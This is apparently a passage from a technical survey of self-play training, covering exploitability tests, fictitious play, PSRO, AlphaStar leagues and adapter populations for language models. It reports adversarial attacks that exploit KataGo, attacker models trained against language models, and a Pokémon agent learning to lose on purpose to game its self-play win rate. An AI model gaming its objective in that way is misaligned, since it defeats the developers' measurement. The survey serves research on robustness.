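Opponents from outside the run can expose weaknesses that all its checkpoints share, but a good player isn't necessarily good at finding them. *Approximate exploitability* gives an example from Leduc poker. An agent trained for 100,000 games with a standard reinforcement learning method lost 0.72 chips per game to a near-equilibrium player. The best response to the agent, meaning the strategy that wins the most against it, would have won about 2.39 chips per game. That is slightly more than the best response to a player who moves at random would win.

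Cooperative models instead need to be tested with partners from separate runs, which is called cross-play. If scores are much lower across runs than within them, the agents probably rely on private conventions, as in the lever game.

Training takes most of the compute, and the test itself takes little. One SPIRAL run with a 4-billion-parameter model takes about 25 hours on eight H100 GPUs, so three seeds would take about 75 hours. For the eight Advantage Alignment agents that Piche and colleagues trained, the test would add 28 pairings, or 7,168 games at the 256 games per pairing they used.

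Cross-play misses habits that every run shares, which may come from the pretrained model they all started from. Play with people can reveal these habits, as the Hanabi games with the board game club did. Such tests are slow, and a small sample is enough to detect only large differences. With 20 games, the standard error of a win rate can be as high as 11 percentage points. Ding used a quicker check, comparing statistics from the badminton agents' rallies with records of human matches, but an agent can resemble people in these averages and still play badly against them.

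### Exact exploitability in small games

In some small games, researchers can measure exploitability directly. Kuhn Poker has 12 decision points, because each of the two players can face two situations with each of three cards. A researcher can give the model each of the 12 prompts 400 times, estimate how often it chooses each move, and calculate the best response by working backwards from the end of the game. This requires 4,800 responses from the model but doesn't require an opponent to play against.

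A test against a best response can give a very different result from a test against an equilibrium player, such as the one Yuan and colleagues used for MARSHAL. For example, a first player might always bet with the jack and the king, and check with the queen and then call a bet two times in three. Against an equilibrium opponent, this player loses 0.056 chips per game, the best result possible from that seat. An opponent playing the best response calls every bet with the queen, because half of those bets are bluffs, and the first player's loss rises to 0.278 chips per game.

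Exploitability soon becomes impractical to calculate exactly as games get larger. *Approximate exploitability* describes the calculation as barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, and impossible for the no-limit version, which has about $10^{160}$. Exact calculation is practical in a small game like Kuhn Poker, but a model that plays Kuhn Poker soundly may still be easy to exploit in a negotiation.

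Small games can also help explain why a model plays badly. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested language models that had no self-play training. They trained simple classifiers to estimate hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the models' internal activations. Acting optimally on these estimates would have improved the payoff in about 95 per cent of games, so the models often failed to use information they had. The estimates also became less coherent over long interactions, so short test games could miss some failures.

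### Training an attacker

In larger games, the closest substitute for a best response is an attacker trained to beat a frozen copy of the model. In a zero-sum game, the model's average payoffs in the two seats cancel when it plays itself, so the attacker's winnings give a lower bound:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2} u_i(\text{attacker},\, \pi_{-i})$$

This holds for any attacker, apart from sampling error, so the most successful of several attackers gives the best bound.

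Different attackers miss different weaknesses. In two small games with known answers, the learned attackers in *Approximate exploitability* won between 86 and 99.6 per cent of the possible winnings. In a larger poker game, a learned attacker won only 69 per cent of the possible winnings against a player who always calls, while a hand-written poker heuristic won 99 per cent. Against a random player, the learned attacker won 99 per cent and the heuristic won 65 per cent.

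Exploitability also does not measure how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. *Approximate exploitability* suggests also measuring how much training an attacker needs.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The best-known attack of this kind was on KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game to full-strength KataGo, each one started against early versions and moved on to stronger versions as its play improved.

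The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and at that point the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked this trick with a hard-coded rule and trained a second adversary, which learned to capture a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. The second adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72 per cent when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

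Amateurs can beat these adversaries, which beat KataGo, which in turn beats professionals, so the results form a cycle. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the claim by Czarnecki and colleagues that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases. But the result shows only that a very strong player can lose to a weak one with the right trick. It doesn't show that strong players beat one another in cycles, because the adversary is a weak player overall.

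In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of self-play games from hand-made positions containing the ring. The second was to run nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and the third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer.

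| Defence | Attacker | Defender's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (KataGo in 2022) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-made positions | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

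The search settings differ, so the rows are not directly comparable. The defences made attacks harder. For example, the new attacker's win rate against the nine-round defender fell from 81 to 4 per cent when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. But the new attacker used less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender.

The nine-round defender beat every attacker from the earlier rounds, so testing it only against those attackers would have suggested that the defence worked. Training on hand-made positions also stopped the original ring attack, but another adversary found an unrelated attack that gets KataGo to give up two stones. A fair test therefore needs an attacker trained after the defence is complete.

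The ring attack works on both types of network, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the vulnerability. They suggest that playing an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots does little to make a program explore, but they did not test this explanation directly.

### Attackers against language models

Piche and colleagues ran this kind of test by training models against frozen partners. Of these partners, only the Advantage Alignment agents resisted exploitation. All the attackers started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and learned with the same method, so a different attacker might still exploit those agents. Also, because the games are not zero-sum, a best response can benefit both players, so its gains do not directly measure exploitability.

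Liu and colleagues did not test SPIRAL against an attacker trained to beat the finished model, although their fixed-opponent runs had most of the setup for such a test. Training a model against SPIRAL's final checkpoint, instead of the frozen Gemini or Mistral, would give a lower bound on the checkpoint's exploitability.

On a larger scale, *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trains attacking and defending models against each other to make its production models more robust. As in Go, a defender that beats the attackers it trained against may still lose to a new one.

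### Reasoning length and variety of moves

Reasoning length costs almost nothing to record and would have caught SPIRAL's thinking collapse as it happened. But a model can also write long passages that have no effect on its moves. It helps to measure whether its moves depend on the position:

$$H(\text{move}) = H(\text{move}\mid\text{position}) + I(\text{move};\text{position})$$

The left side is the entropy of the model's moves over all positions. The first term on the right is the variety within a single position, and the second, the mutual information, measures how much the choice of move depends on the position. Suppose there are two equally common positions, and the right move is to bet in one and pass in the other:

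| Model | Total entropy | Variety within a position | Dependence on the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves at random | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always makes the right move | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

Total entropy separates the first model from the others but doesn't distinguish random play from perfect play. The test should use the same positions throughout training, because the positions in the model's own games change as its play changes. The healthy level of variety also depends on the game. Always making the same move in a given situation is fine in tic-tac-toe but easy to exploit in poker.

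Rising entropy can also be a warning. When Piche and colleagues' runs with Olmo 3 7B broke down into malformed text, entropy rose sharply, so monitoring only for falling entropy would have missed the failure.

### A minimal set of measurements

No run needs every one of these measurements, since some apply only to cooperative games or to models that set their own tasks.

| Measurement | Failure it detects | Warning sign |
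|---|---|---|
| Reasoning length, invalid moves and dependence of moves on position, throughout training | Loss of reasoning or variety | Reasoning or dependence shrinks towards zero, or invalid moves increase |
| Final checkpoint against unevenly spaced earlier ones | Cycling and forgetting | The final checkpoint loses to an early one |
| Several opponents from outside training | Overfitting to the training partner | Win rates against them fall while training looks normal |
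| Cross-play between at least three seeds | Private conventions | Scores are much lower across runs than within them |
| Players' total payoff compared with the best possible total | Mutual defection | The total falls during training |
| Independent checks of a sample of self-made tasks | Wrong answer keys and repetitive tasks | Errors or duplicates become more common |
| Exact exploitability, or a new attacker against the frozen final model | Weaknesses that other opponents missed | The attacker wins well above the value of the game |

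## How do fictitious play, response oracles and leagues work?

Fictitious play, response oracles and leagues all keep earlier versions of a model as opponents. They do this to break the cycle in which each new version beats only the one before it, and the final checkpoint can lose to an earlier one. The methods differ in which opponents they keep and how often the learner plays each one.

### Fictitious play

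George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951 as a way to solve games by repetition. Each round, a player counts how often each move has been played, plays the best response to those frequencies, and adds that move to the record. In self-play, the record is the player's own history. The table shows a player who starts with rock in rock-paper-scissors and switches whenever another move does equally well.

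| Round | Move | Average so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | (0.50, 0.50, 0) | 0.50 |
| 3 | Paper | (0.33, 0.67, 0) | 0.33 |
| 4 | Scissors | (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) | 0.25 |
| 6 | Scissors | (0.17, 0.33, 0.50) | 0.17 |
| 9 | Rock | (0.44, 0.22, 0.33) | 0.11 |
| 30 | Paper | (0.33, 0.37, 0.30) | 0.03 |
| 100 | Paper | (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.01 |

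The player's average strategy approaches one third each of rock, paper and scissors, but from round 4 on its moves cycle endlessly through scissors three times, rock three times and paper three times. Each of these moves has an exploitability of 1 on its own. The solution is the average over the whole history, so a researcher who keeps only the newest version is left with an exploitable move.

How fast the average converges depends on details such as how the player breaks ties. If the player instead keeps its current move in a tie, its runs of the same move last 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 rounds, and so on. Each successive run is still a smaller share of the rounds played so far, so the average converges, but after 100 rounds its exploitability is 0.08 instead of 0.01.

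Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. Later work proved convergence for some other classes, including games in which all players receive the same payoff. Convergence does not hold in general, and Lloyd Shapley gave a counterexample in 1964 that resembles rock-paper-scissors. One player scores a point when the two moves match, the other scores a point when its move beats the first player's, and otherwise nobody scores. If both start with rock and keep their current move in a tie, the first player repeats its successive moves for 3, 11, 31, 73 and 164 rounds. Each new stretch takes up more than half of the history so far, so the averages keep swinging.

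### Averaging with neural networks

Fictitious self-play applies the idea to reinforcement learning. The learner trains against its saved checkpoints, each chosen with equal probability, and is then added to them. Zhang and colleagues' survey of self-play also describes a compromise, δ-uniform self-play, which samples only the more recent checkpoints. With 100 checkpoints and δ = 0.8, the learner trains against roughly the newest 20.

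A player can average whole policies by picking one at random before each game. In a game with several decisions, averaging the policies' probabilities at each decision can produce a different strategy. Suppose that in Kuhn Poker, version A checks with the queen and then calls any bet. Version B always bets with the queen, so it never learns how to respond to a bet after checking, and happens to fold. A player who picks one version at random before each game will call every bet that follows a check with the queen, because only A ever checks. Averaging the two versions' probabilities at each decision would make the player fold to half of those bets.

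Neural fictitious self-play, which Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced in 2016, avoids this problem by learning the average from recorded play. Each player has two networks:

1. The best-response network estimates the value of each action by reinforcement learning, using a memory of recent games.
2. The average-policy network learns by imitation to predict which actions the best-response network has chosen over the whole of training.

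Before each game, a player randomly picks one of the two networks, usually the average policy, so that opponents learn to respond to the average. In the remaining games (10 per cent in the original experiments), it plays the best response and adds those actions to the imitation memory. When this memory is full, new entries replace random old ones in a way that keeps actions from early in training as likely to remain as recent ones. In the poker example, version B would add nothing to the memory after a check, so its untrained fold would not affect the average.

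Saving checkpoints and sampling from them is simpler than keeping two memories, and Zhang and colleagues note that more recent work often does this. But a developer then needs the whole collection to play the average policy, drawing a new checkpoint for each game.

### Choosing which past opponents to play

Drawing checkpoints uniformly wastes games on opponents the learner already beats. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, addressed this with prioritised fictitious self-play. Their program, DeepMind's AlphaStar, plays a real-time strategy game in which two players build armies and see only part of the map. If the learner beats opponent $j$ with probability $p_j$, it meets that opponent with probability

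$$P(j) = \frac{f(p_j)}{\sum_k f(p_k)}$$

The function $f$ sets the priorities. For three opponents that the learner beats 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time, the shares of games are:

| Weighting $f(p)$ | Beaten 90% of the time | Beaten 50% | Beaten 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| $1-p$ | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| $(1-p)^2$ | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| $p(1-p)$ | 18% | 50% | 32% |

With $(1-p)^2$, the learner spends most of its time on the opponent that beats it most often. This helps remove weaknesses, but an opponent that wins every game gets the largest weight and provides almost no training signal. The last weighting is proportional to the variance of a win-or-lose reward, so it gives the most weight to even matches and none to an opponent that always wins.

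Both weightings assign zero weight to an opponent that the learner always beats. If the learner later forgets how to beat it, no training game will reveal this, so someone has to keep measuring the win rates.

Prioritising opponents can produce a learning signal where uniform sampling produces none. Suppose the pool consists of three players, who always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, and the learner plays (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Against a uniform draw from this pool, every move earns 0 on average, so the learner has no reason to change. Counting a tie as half a win, the learner scores 50, 45 and 55 per cent against the three opponents. If opponents are weighted by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the learner's score against them, it meets rock 33 per cent of the time, paper 40 per cent and scissors 27 per cent. Against this mixture, rock earns −0.132, paper +0.063 and scissors +0.070. A gradient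 step of size 0.1 moves the learner to (0.387, 0.306, 0.307), about 20 per cent closer to equilibrium. In plain self-play, a step of the same size from the same point moved it slightly away.

This depends on small updates. If the learner switched to a full best response each time, it would cycle from rock to scissors to paper and back to rock, and prioritising would only reverse the direction. The calculation also assumes exact gradients and a pool that already contains all three moves.

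### Response oracles

Fictitious play gives old policies equal weight even if better ones have made them useless. The double oracle method, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, chooses the weights by solving a smaller game. It keeps a list of policies for each player and repeats four steps:

1. Fill in a table of the average payoffs between the policies on the lists.
2. Find the equilibrium of the game in which players may choose only from these policies.
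3. Find the best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture, considering every policy in the full game.
4. If the response gains nothing, stop. Otherwise, add it to the list.

Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric, so both players can share one list:

| Policies on the list | Equilibrium mixture | Best response in the full game | Its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
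| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing does better | 0 |

The process ends with three policies. Zhang and colleagues run the same example for one more round and add the even mixture as a fourth policy, but it earns no more than the other three and changes nothing.

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, the method always ends at an equilibrium, because it stops only when no policy in the full game gains against either player's mixture, and it can't add new pure strategies forever. It may need many of them, though. Even Kuhn Poker has 27 distinct plans for the first player and 64 for the second. Progress can also be uneven. In the table, the mixture's exploitability stays at 1 until the method adds the last policy.

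Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO, 2017) extends this to games too large for exact calculation. It replaces the exact best response with a policy trained by reinforcement learning and allows other rules for choosing the mixture. PSRO becomes plain self-play if the rule puts all the weight on the newest policy, and fictitious self-play if it weights all policies equally.

The guarantee then depends on how well the training works. Suppose that after adding paper, the learner trains against a paper player and doesn't find scissors. The measured gain is zero and the process stops, although the true exploitability is still 1. PSRO has the same weakness as any test that relies on a trained attacker, and its training has to succeed in every round.

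The payoff table also takes many games to fill. Thirty policies have 435 pairings. At 400 games each, that is 174,000 games, more than three times the number of samples in SPIRAL's training run. Adding a thirty-first policy requires another 12,000 games and another training run. Sampling errors in the table can change the mixture a lot. If two policies are equally good but one wins 51 per cent of the measured games, the equilibrium puts all its weight on that one. These errors do limited harm, because the payoffs of near-equal policies barely differ. If every entry in the table is accurate to within $\varepsilon$, no policy on the list can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ against the resulting mixture.

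Much of the later work tries to reduce the number of rounds or the time the rounds take. Pipeline PSRO trains several responses in parallel. Extensive-Form Double Oracle lets a player mix policies at every decision instead of choosing one before the game, and the number of rounds it needs grows only linearly with the number of decision points.

Other variants try to make the population more diverse. Diversity helps only if the new policies require different counter-strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, ten rock players that differ only in their wording add nothing strategically. Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of diversity measure, based on how policies behave, how they perform against others, and how exploitable the population is as a whole.

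One variant, rectified PSRO, does nearly the opposite of prioritised fictitious self-play. Each policy trains only against opponents that it already beats or ties with. This makes sense if the aim is a population of specialists that each improve at what they already do well. A developer who wants one agent without weaknesses would instead give more weight to the opponents that beat it.

### The AlphaStar league

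AlphaStar combines prioritised sampling with agents whose job is to attack. Every agent starts from a network trained to imitate human games, and then learns by reinforcement learning. From time to time, an agent adds a frozen copy of itself to the league. The three types of agent differ mainly in their opponents:

| Agent | Number | Opponents | Returns to the human-trained network? |
|---|---|---|---|
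| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents, and all frozen players by prioritised sampling | No |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents | Periodically |
| League exploiter | 6 | All frozen players, by prioritised sampling | Periodically |

Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares. An exploiter doesn't have to play well in general. When it finds a trick that works, its frozen copy stays in the league, and the main agents keep meeting it until they learn to beat it. The regular resets push exploiters to find new tricks. The survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes main exploiters as also playing earlier versions of the main agents, which would give a newly reset exploiter some opponents it can beat.

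Each of the 12 agents trained on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, and the league grew to almost 900 players. A full payoff table for that many players would have about 400,000 pairings. The final main agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players on the official server.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this system in a simpler setting with one map and one of the game's three races. They estimated each rating from 11,000 games against a separate set of test agents.

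| Main agents trained with | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling of past versions | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritised sampling | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised sampling | 1,540 | 71% |

The win rates in the last column are averages over the course of training. Training only against past opponents prevented forgetting, but learning was much slower. Self-play produced a strong agent that lost more than half its games to some earlier version of itself. The mixture resisted forgetting nearly as well as any method could be expected to, with no loss of strength. Its 21-point rating lead over self-play corresponds to a win rate of only 53 per cent, so the ratings alone would have given little reason to keep past opponents.

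Exploiters made a larger difference to the ratings. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. With these additions, a score for how hard the whole league is to exploit rose from 6 to 35 and then to 62 per cent. Each added agent also needs training, so the larger leagues probably used more computation in total, which may explain some of the gain.

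Vinyals and colleagues report several signs that training in the full league did not cycle. The equilibrium mixture of all the players gave little weight to old ones, and the main agents got better against held-out opponents that followed specific human strategies. The main exploiters also became less successful over time, but this is weaker evidence. Each reset returns an exploiter to the same starting point while the main agents keep improving, so an exploiter might fail because it has too little time to catch up, even if the main agent still has a serious weakness.

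Vinyals and colleagues say that AlphaStar's games on the public server don't directly measure how exploitable it is under repeated play. It played under anonymous accounts, so people could not study it and come back with a plan. KataGo was also far stronger than almost all human players, and attacks on it still succeeded.

A league also has a different goal from PSRO. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023), which implements both for simulated football, describes the league's main agent as trying to beat everyone in the population, whereas PSRO trains against a mixture chosen by game theory. No policy can beat everyone in rock-paper-scissors, so the league's goal makes more sense in games where a sufficiently good player can beat almost all weaker ones, whatever their style.

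Copying AlphaStar's league with less computing power may not be enough. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes another StarCraft agent, first trained in a league of one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The system generated game data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from it at 1/30. The paper reports that this first attempt was disappointing, although reinforcement learning improved the agents.

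### More than two players, or shared interests

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy protects a player because the opponent can hurt that player only by gaining. With three players, this protection can fail even if payoffs still sum to zero. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who is alone in their choice gives one point to each of the others. If all three choose at random, they are in equilibrium and each averages zero. But if two of them switch to always choosing heads and the third keeps choosing at random, the third is alone in half the rounds and loses one point per round on average. Neither of the other two could have caused this loss by switching alone.

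When players' interests overlap, there may also be several equilibria with different payoffs, and computing one can be too hard. Some PSRO variants therefore use a different solution in step 2. One uses α-Rank, and another uses correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring it. These solutions are easier to compute, but they don't restore the guarantee against arbitrary opponents, and a correlated equilibrium needs a signal that all the players follow.

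In purely cooperative games, the methods can stop too early. If PSRO starts with a policy that always pulls the fourth lever in the lever game, the best response is also to pull the fourth lever, so it stops with one policy. Fictitious play stays with the fourth lever too. Both have found an equilibrium, but both would fail with a partner who prefers the seventh. A cooperative agent needs a population of partners with different conventions, and nothing in either method encourages that variety.

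### Varied opponents in Pokémon

Few groups can afford to train anything like AlphaStar, so comparisons on smaller networks are useful, even though they disagree. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared self-play, fictitious play and double oracle in competitive Pokémon's two-against-two format. Players bring teams of six creatures, and the right strategy depends heavily on both teams. The researchers trained separate agents on 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams, either from scratch or from a network that imitated human games. Every method had the same number of training steps. The Elo ratings come from 100 games per pairing and are comparable only within a row.

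| Teams | Self-play | Fictitious play | Double oracle | Imitation, then self-play | Imitation, then fictitious play | Imitation, then double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,681 | 1,717 | 1,573 | 1,721 | 1,768 | 1,627 |
| 3 | 1,631 | 1,609 | 1,523 | 1,736 | 1,689 | 1,708 |
| 10 | 1,634 | 1,604 | 1,562 | 1,692 | 1,730 | 1,743 |
| 30 | 1,508 | 1,538 | 1,514 | 1,612 | 1,647 | 1,642 |

No method is consistently best. Angliss and colleagues say that fictitious play seems the most reliable, but they don't consider the comparison settled. Among the agents trained from scratch on one team, the results form a cycle: fictitious play beat self-play 70–30, self-play beat double oracle 95–5, and double oracle beat fictitious play 62–38. None of these three agents is clearly the strongest, and new training runs could reverse some of the results.

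To test exploitability, Angliss and colleagues trained an attacker for 3 million steps against the highest-rated agent for each number of teams. All four attackers won about 100 per cent of their games. The four agents covered all three training methods, so keeping past opponents did not make an agent hard to exploit at this scale.

Part of the reason may be that, for fictitious play, the researchers used the final response to the pool as the finished agent, while the theory's guarantee applies only to the average strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the final response is always a single move. Researchers could test how much of the weakness comes from this choice by attacking a player that draws a checkpoint at random from the pool before each game.

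The benchmark also separates variety of opponents from variety of situations. Training with more teams made the agent more general but much weaker with a single team. The best 1-team agent beat the best 30-team agent 92–8 with the one team both had trained with, but lost 67–33 with four teams that neither had seen.

Angliss and colleagues also found a degenerate equilibrium. When they prevented both sides from using the same team, an agent could learn to lose on purpose with one team and win with the other. In self-play, the same network plays both sides, so each deliberate loss is also a win for it and doesn't lower its average win rate.

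### Varied opponents in drone racing

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence for variety in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small neural networks to race quadrotor drones through gates at up to 22 metres per second, with up to four drones on the track. Their league has no exploiters. The learner's opponents come from its own past checkpoints 75 per cent of the time, with later checkpoints more likely to be chosen. The rest come from 20 fixed policies, of which four learned to fly alone and ignore other drones, and 16 came from a run in which four separate networks learned together.

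The researchers simulated 64,000 four-player races between agents trained by different methods. Agents trained only against past versions of themselves completed about 80 per cent of the course on average, with a lap time of 5.06 seconds. League-trained agents had the highest completion rate and were faster, at 4.96 seconds. Agents trained alone were the fastest, at 4.93 seconds, and took the most first places, but they crashed in most of their races.

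Private conventions can also form outside language. The four networks that learned together avoided one another almost perfectly by settling on complementary racing lines. When Geles and colleagues raced each network against copies of itself, the completion rate fell to about 60 per cent because all the copies followed the same line.

Some of the league's advantage may come from familiarity with the test opponents. The test races included solo-trained and jointly trained agents, the same two kinds that made up the league's fixed pool. The agents trained only against their own past versions had not trained against either kind. The tests in which every drone used the same policy avoid this problem. With four drones, both methods had completion rates of around 90 per cent. With more drones than in training, the league-trained policy did better, although its completion rate still fell to 56 per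 cent with eight.

The main result, that the league cut crashes by more than half, is relative to agents that couldn't see their opponents. The comparison with fictitious self-play is a better test of opponent variety. It suggests that 20 well-chosen outside opponents can add variety that an agent's past checkpoints lack, because those checkpoints tend to share the learner's style.

### The current opponent on a short budget

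Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, reports a contrary result. Big 2 is a four-player card game in which the first player to get rid of all their cards wins. Patwa trained each agent on a laptop for 320,000 games against either the current policy, a mixture that included up to 20 past checkpoints, or a fixed set of rules called Smart. The agents learned with either PPO or Monte Carlo Q, which estimates the value of each play from final game scores. The table gives win rates over 1,000 games against three rule-based opponents, where an average player would win 25 per cent.

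| Method | Training opponent | Against random | Against Greedy | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO | Checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO | Smart | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Current policy | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Checkpoints | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Smart | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

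Training against the current policy came first in all six comparisons, even against Smart, the only opponent one group had trained against. Patwa suggests that old checkpoints make mistakes the learner already knows how to punish, so playing them uses up a short training budget. The individual differences are small. The gap of 2.9 points between the first two PPO agents against Smart is about 1.3 standard errors, and each agent comes from a single training run.

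The amount of data is another possible explanation. When the current policy plays all four seats, the learner trains on the decisions from every seat. Against Smart, it trains on the decisions from only one seat, and it doesn't train on the checkpoints' decisions either. The current-policy agent therefore gets up to four times as many examples from the same number of games. Patwa could test this explanation by matching the number of recorded decisions instead of the number of games.

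Testing against these three opponents also can't show whether an agent has forgotten how to beat its earlier versions, which is the main problem past opponents are meant to solve. In AlphaStar's ablation, agents trained by self-play also learned much faster than those trained by fictitious play, and their weakness appeared only in tests against their own past versions. Patwa's finding fits that pattern, since an agent in a short run gains most from an evenly matched opponent and has less to forget than it would in a longer run.

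## Do past opponents and populations help language models?

Patwa's card-playing agents were small enough to train on a laptop. Each extra language-model opponent has billions of weights, and at the game and reasoning lengths reported for SPIRAL, a single game runs to well over a thousand words. Whether past opponents are worth having therefore depends partly on how much memory and computation they require.

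### What a pool of opponents costs

PSRO needs a table of results between all its policies, and $n$ policies have $n(n-1)/2$ pairings. Twenty policies have 190 pairings, so at 100 games each the table takes 19,000 games. If the games last as long as SPIRAL's did by step 128, the policies generate about 145,000 responses that aren't used for training. Each win rate still has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

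Fictitious play needs no table, so it takes less compute, but it produces less training data because the learner doesn't train on an old checkpoint's moves. A learner that plays half its games against old checkpoints gets about a quarter fewer responses to learn from.

Keeping many models loaded also requires a lot of memory. A model with 7.6 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so loading twenty of them needs about 300 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of four 80-gigabyte GPUs. Training them all would take several times more.

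Low-rank adapters (LoRA) greatly reduce the memory a population needs. The developer freezes the original model and trains only a small correction to some of its weight matrices. A matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ are tall, thin matrices. If $W$ has 3,584 rows and 3,584 columns, it contains 12.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 32 needs only 229,000. One copy of the base model can then serve the whole population. Each member adds only its adapter, typically tens of megabytes, so twenty adapters fit in about a gigabyte.

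However, adapters do not reduce the number of games. They may also limit how different the opponents can be, since every member of the population starts with the same base model's knowledge and blind spots.

### PopuLoRA: a population of adapters

Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026), in *PopuLoRA*, used adapters to extend Absolute Zero, the system in which one model writes programming problems and solves them. Their main population has four proposers and four solvers, all adapters on a frozen Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Each training step works as follows:

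1. The program pairs each proposer with a solver, favouring even matches according to TrueSkill, a rating system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.
2. The proposer writes 72 problems. A solver might have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or work out the function from examples.
3. The solver attempts each valid problem eight times, and a Python program checks the answers.
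4. Both adapters learn from their rewards.

Every ten steps, the program also replaces the lowest-rated quarter of each group with new adapters. It makes each new adapter by adding noise to a highly rated one or by combining two highly rated ones, for example by taking each layer from one or the other.

A proposer gets −1 for an invalid problem, 0 for a problem that the solver never gets right, and otherwise the share of attempts that fail. If the solver's true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward for a valid problem is

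$$(1-p) - (1-p)^8$$

This is highest, at 0.65, when $p$ is about 26 per cent. The proposer therefore gets the most reward for problems harder than those R-Zero targets, where $p$ is one half, but it gets no reward for impossible ones.

The comparison run used one adapter for both roles. Its solver soon solved nearly every problem, and its problems became simpler by every measure in the paper, such as length and depth of nesting. The reward helps explain why this state is stable. Once the solver succeeds at every valid problem, the proposer earns about 0 for any valid problem and −1 for an invalid one. It can then improve its reward only by avoiding invalid problems, and simple programs are the least likely to be invalid. In the population, problems grew more complex and the solvers' success rates rose and fell.

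Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested the adapters on three programming and seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Set-up | Adapters | Estimated hours for 200 steps | Proposers' average score | Solvers' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0 | | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| One adapter in both roles | 1 | 61 | 42.3 | 42.3 |
| One proposer, one solver | 2 | | 44.9 | 45.4 |
| Four proposers, four solvers | 8 | 80 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
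| Eight proposers, eight solvers (scores after 100 steps) | 16 | 110 | 42.6 | 42.5 |

A single pair did as well as a population of eight. The population scored about ten points higher on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, but the pair averaged about a point higher on the other nine benchmarks. Giving the two roles separate weights did help, as it had in R-Zero. The largest population trained for only half as long, so its lower scores are weak evidence about the effect of size.

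Surprisingly, the proposers scored within about half a point of the solvers, even though they learned to write problems rather than solve them. An arms race in which solvers improve by facing ever harder problems doesn't explain this well. Some of the gain may come from skills both roles practise, such as reasoning about code or answering in a usable format.

Several other details weaken the evidence. The baseline's average has a reported spread of 3.2 points, about as large as its gap to the population. On the AIME 2024 competition, the population scores 11.7 to the baseline's 6.7 in the main text, but 5.8 to the baseline's 8.3 in the appendix. The table above uses the appendix figures. The paper also matches computation per adapter, not in total, so the population generated several times as much data as the baseline. Batching kept the extra time to 31 per cent, but a fairer test would give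 the single adapter the same total number of attempts as the population.

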